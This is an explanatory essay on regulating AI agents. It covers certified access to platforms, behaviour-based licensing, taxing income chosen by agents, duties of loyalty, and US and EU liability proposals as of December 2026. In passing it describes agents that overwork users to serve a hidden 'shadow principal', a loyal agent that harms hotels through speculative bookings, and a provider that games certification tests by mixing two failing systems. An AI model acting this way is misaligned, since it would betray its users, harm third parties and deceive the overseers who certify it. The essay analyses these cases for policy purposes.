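### Certified agents

An AI agent that shops or books travel for a user often works inside her account on another company's platform. The platform may want to keep agents out to prevent fraud or to protect its advertising income. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compare three rules for when it can do so. Under *platform control*, the platform can block any agent. Under *user control*, the user has a right to appoint an agent. Under *certified delegation*, the platform must admit agents that meet a published risk standard and can block the rest.

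In their model, the user, the agent's provider and the platform each invest before they bargain over the gains. For example, the provider might adapt its agent to the site. They divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join.

Under platform control, the user and the provider can produce no value without the platform's consent, so they have little bargaining power and invest little. Under user control, they can produce some value without the platform, and each one's payoff rises by a sixth of that value. But the provider still receives only a third of the benefit from making its agent safer, so it invests too little in safety.

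Certification raises welfare above its level under platform control if

ΔW(user and provider) + ΔW(platform) + ΔW(risk) > F + c + χ.

The left side adds up the gains from the changes in each party's investment and from lower risk. On the right, F is the fixed cost of certification, c is the provider's cost of compliance, and χ is the cost of monitoring and settling disputes. With parameters that Zhang and Xu chose for illustration, the outcomes are:

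| Arrangement | Welfare | Shortfall from first best |
|---|---|---|
| First best | 10.90 | – |
| Platform control | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation, best standard | 9.86 | 9.5% |

These figures exclude the costs on the right side of the condition, so certification is better than user control only if those costs total less than 0.87.

Only about 2% of the gain over platform control comes from lower risk. Nearly all the rest comes from making the provider invest more, because a single quantity in the model determines both how useful and how safe the agent is. A real provider might spend heavily on audit logs without making its agent any more useful, which would make the gain much smaller. The provider would not meet the best standard voluntarily, so the scheme might need a subsidy. A standard that is too lax gives a result close to user control, while one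 that is too strict leads to platform control because providers don't apply.

A certifier may also have to judge an agent purely by its behaviour. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann et al., 2026) works out when this is enough to keep out providers that break a rule without losing those that comply. Suppose the rule is that a system must handle more than 90% of cases correctly. The regulator charges an entry fee of €90 and lets the provider earn €100 if the system passes one randomly drawn test, and nothing if it fails. Only a provider whose system meets the rule expects to make money, so the regulator does not need to know the system's success rate as long as the provider does.

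Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind exists only if mixing two systems that break the rule never produces one that satisfies it, and the set of failing systems includes its boundary. Many sensible rules don't meet the first condition. Suppose a system must be at least 80% accurate for men and for women. One system scores 95% for men and 70% for women, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that picks between them at random for each case scores 82.5% for both groups and passes. A licence designed to make this unprofitable also drives out an honest provider whose single system scores 82.5% for both groups.

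There may be no tests for the most serious risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that its main requirements, including risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist.

### Taxing income that an agent chose

Governments normally learn something about people's welfare from their choices. If a worker picks her own hours, she stops when the pay for another hour is no longer worth the time and effort to her. If a small tax rise then leads her to work slightly less, the change in hours itself barely affects her welfare. The government therefore only needs to count the extra tax it takes from her and the revenue it loses because she works less.

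*Welfare-Opaque Income* shows that this shortcut fails when an AI agent picks a worker's hours. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and keeps $16 after a 20% tax. If a tax rise leads her to work one hour less, the government loses $4 in revenue.

| Who chose the hours | What the last hour cost the worker | Her gain from dropping it | Net effect with lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker | $16 | $0 | −$4 |
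| An agent that overworks her | $19 | $3 | −$1 |
| An agent that finds her too little work | $12 | −$4 | −$8 |

The government sees the same income and the same response in all three cases. What it cannot see is χ, the worker's gain from earning one more dollar, which is 0, −0.15 and 0.20 in the three rows. (This counts a dollar to her the same as a dollar of revenue.) The usual formula for the best tax rate gains a term:

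T = (A − Bχ)/(A + B),

where A is the social gain from moving money from higher earners to the public budget, and B measures how strongly income responds to tax. If 20% is the best rate for workers who choose for themselves, it becomes 32% with the first agent and 4% with the second, provided that nothing else in the formula changes.

*Welfare-Opaque Income* notes that correcting a bad agent's objective or letting users overrule it would be more direct than a tax. But a government that sets income tax still needs to know χ, or at least its range, and tax returns don't contain this information. Audits of the agents might reveal it. The platform may also respond to a tax change by steering workers more or less strongly, and theory doesn't determine which.

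### Duties of loyalty

When an agent overworks its user to benefit a platform, the platform is what Stocker and Lehr (2025) call a *shadow principal* in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. Developers and advertisers can also be shadow principals, and the user may not know that they influence the agent.

Agency law imposes a duty of loyalty on human agents of this sort. The agent may not profit personally from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal or exploit confidential information. Kolt discusses how to adapt this duty to AI. AI agents could be required to disclose conflicts of interest, and the law could presume disloyalty unless the agent can explain how its actions served the user. This presumption puts the burden of proof on the party that has the information.

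A duty of loyalty can align an agent with its user while leaving the user's interests in conflict with society's. Suppose a travel agent earns a €30 commission by booking a hotel that is worth €50 less to the user than the best alternative. A duty of loyalty prevents this and saves €20 overall. But the agent might also be able to save its user €20 by holding rooms at several hotels and cancelling at the last minute, which costs the hotels €60. If the hotels' terms allow it, a perfectly loyal agent will do this, and society loses €40.

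Kolt therefore rejects "single-minded loyalty" as the goal and wants agents to serve a wider range of interests. Agency law offers some precedents, since agents need only follow lawful instructions and a trustee with several beneficiaries must treat them impartially. But if an agent weighs everyone's interests, someone must decide how much each interest counts, and a user may hesitate to rely on an agent that might side with the hotel. Charging the user for late cancellations would avoid this conflict, because a loyal agent would then take the hotels' losses into account for its user's sake.

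### The law in December 2026

The main US federal proposals are still bills or drafts. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump in September, but the accord's measures, such as safety audits, are largely voluntary. Democrats take control of Congress in January.

Several proposals would make AI companies pay for harm. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This matters because agency law generally limits a principal's liability to foreseeable harms, and developers did not foresee many of the incidents of 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Democrats and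 a Republican in the House of Representatives have released an outline of the draft.

According to Dickinson Wright, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which two senators announced in October, could impose civil and criminal liability on both the builders and the business users of agents that hack other systems. The AI LEAD Act, as published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, would create a federal product liability system for AI. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes another draft, the Trump America AI Act, which would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

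The RISE Act of 2025, by contrast, would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclose how they trained their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Disclosure helps customers who can choose another product, but it does little for outsiders, who never chose the product.

Other proposals rely on reporting and inspection. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced in July 2026 (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte's Democratic co-author has since been reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in force.

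Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would let the government block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. None of the incidents disclosed so far has done that much harm. The draft would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill puts the company's business interests first and could make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today.

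California has gone furthest towards certification. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the state has passed one law on independent organisations that assess AI systems and another that creates a register of AI auditors.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. These rules address the victim's lack of information, but the directive excludes a good deal of harm. Only individuals can claim, and not for purely financial losses, so a public agency that spent weeks repairing a hacked website would get nothing.

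### Mandatory limits on AI-assisted AI development

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would restrict how developers build AI as well as what they release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that developers would assess risks before training a model, and outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. The government could block unsafe models. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei wants development to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but he opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

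A company may sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone. Suppose there are five developers, and each one that waits reduces the expected harm to every developer, itself included, by 20. Waiting costs a developer 15 in delayed income, plus 25 in lost customers if its rivals don't wait. A developer that waits alone gains 20 and loses 40, but if all five wait, each gains 100 and loses 15. Voluntary restraint fails here even though every developer would vote for a binding limit.

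David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for regulated companies shaping the rules for their own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Evaluations and risk assessments have fixed costs, which burden a small developer more than Anthropic. The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would first slow whichever company had the strongest model and give its rivals time to catch up.

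The example of the five developers also shows that a rule can benefit both the industry and society, so a rule should not be condemned just because Anthropic would gain from it. The rule may still not be strict enough, because developers would choose a limit that suited all of them without counting harm to everyone else. Common Dreams quotes Representative Greg Casar, who considers Amodei's plan too weak and has proposed a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".
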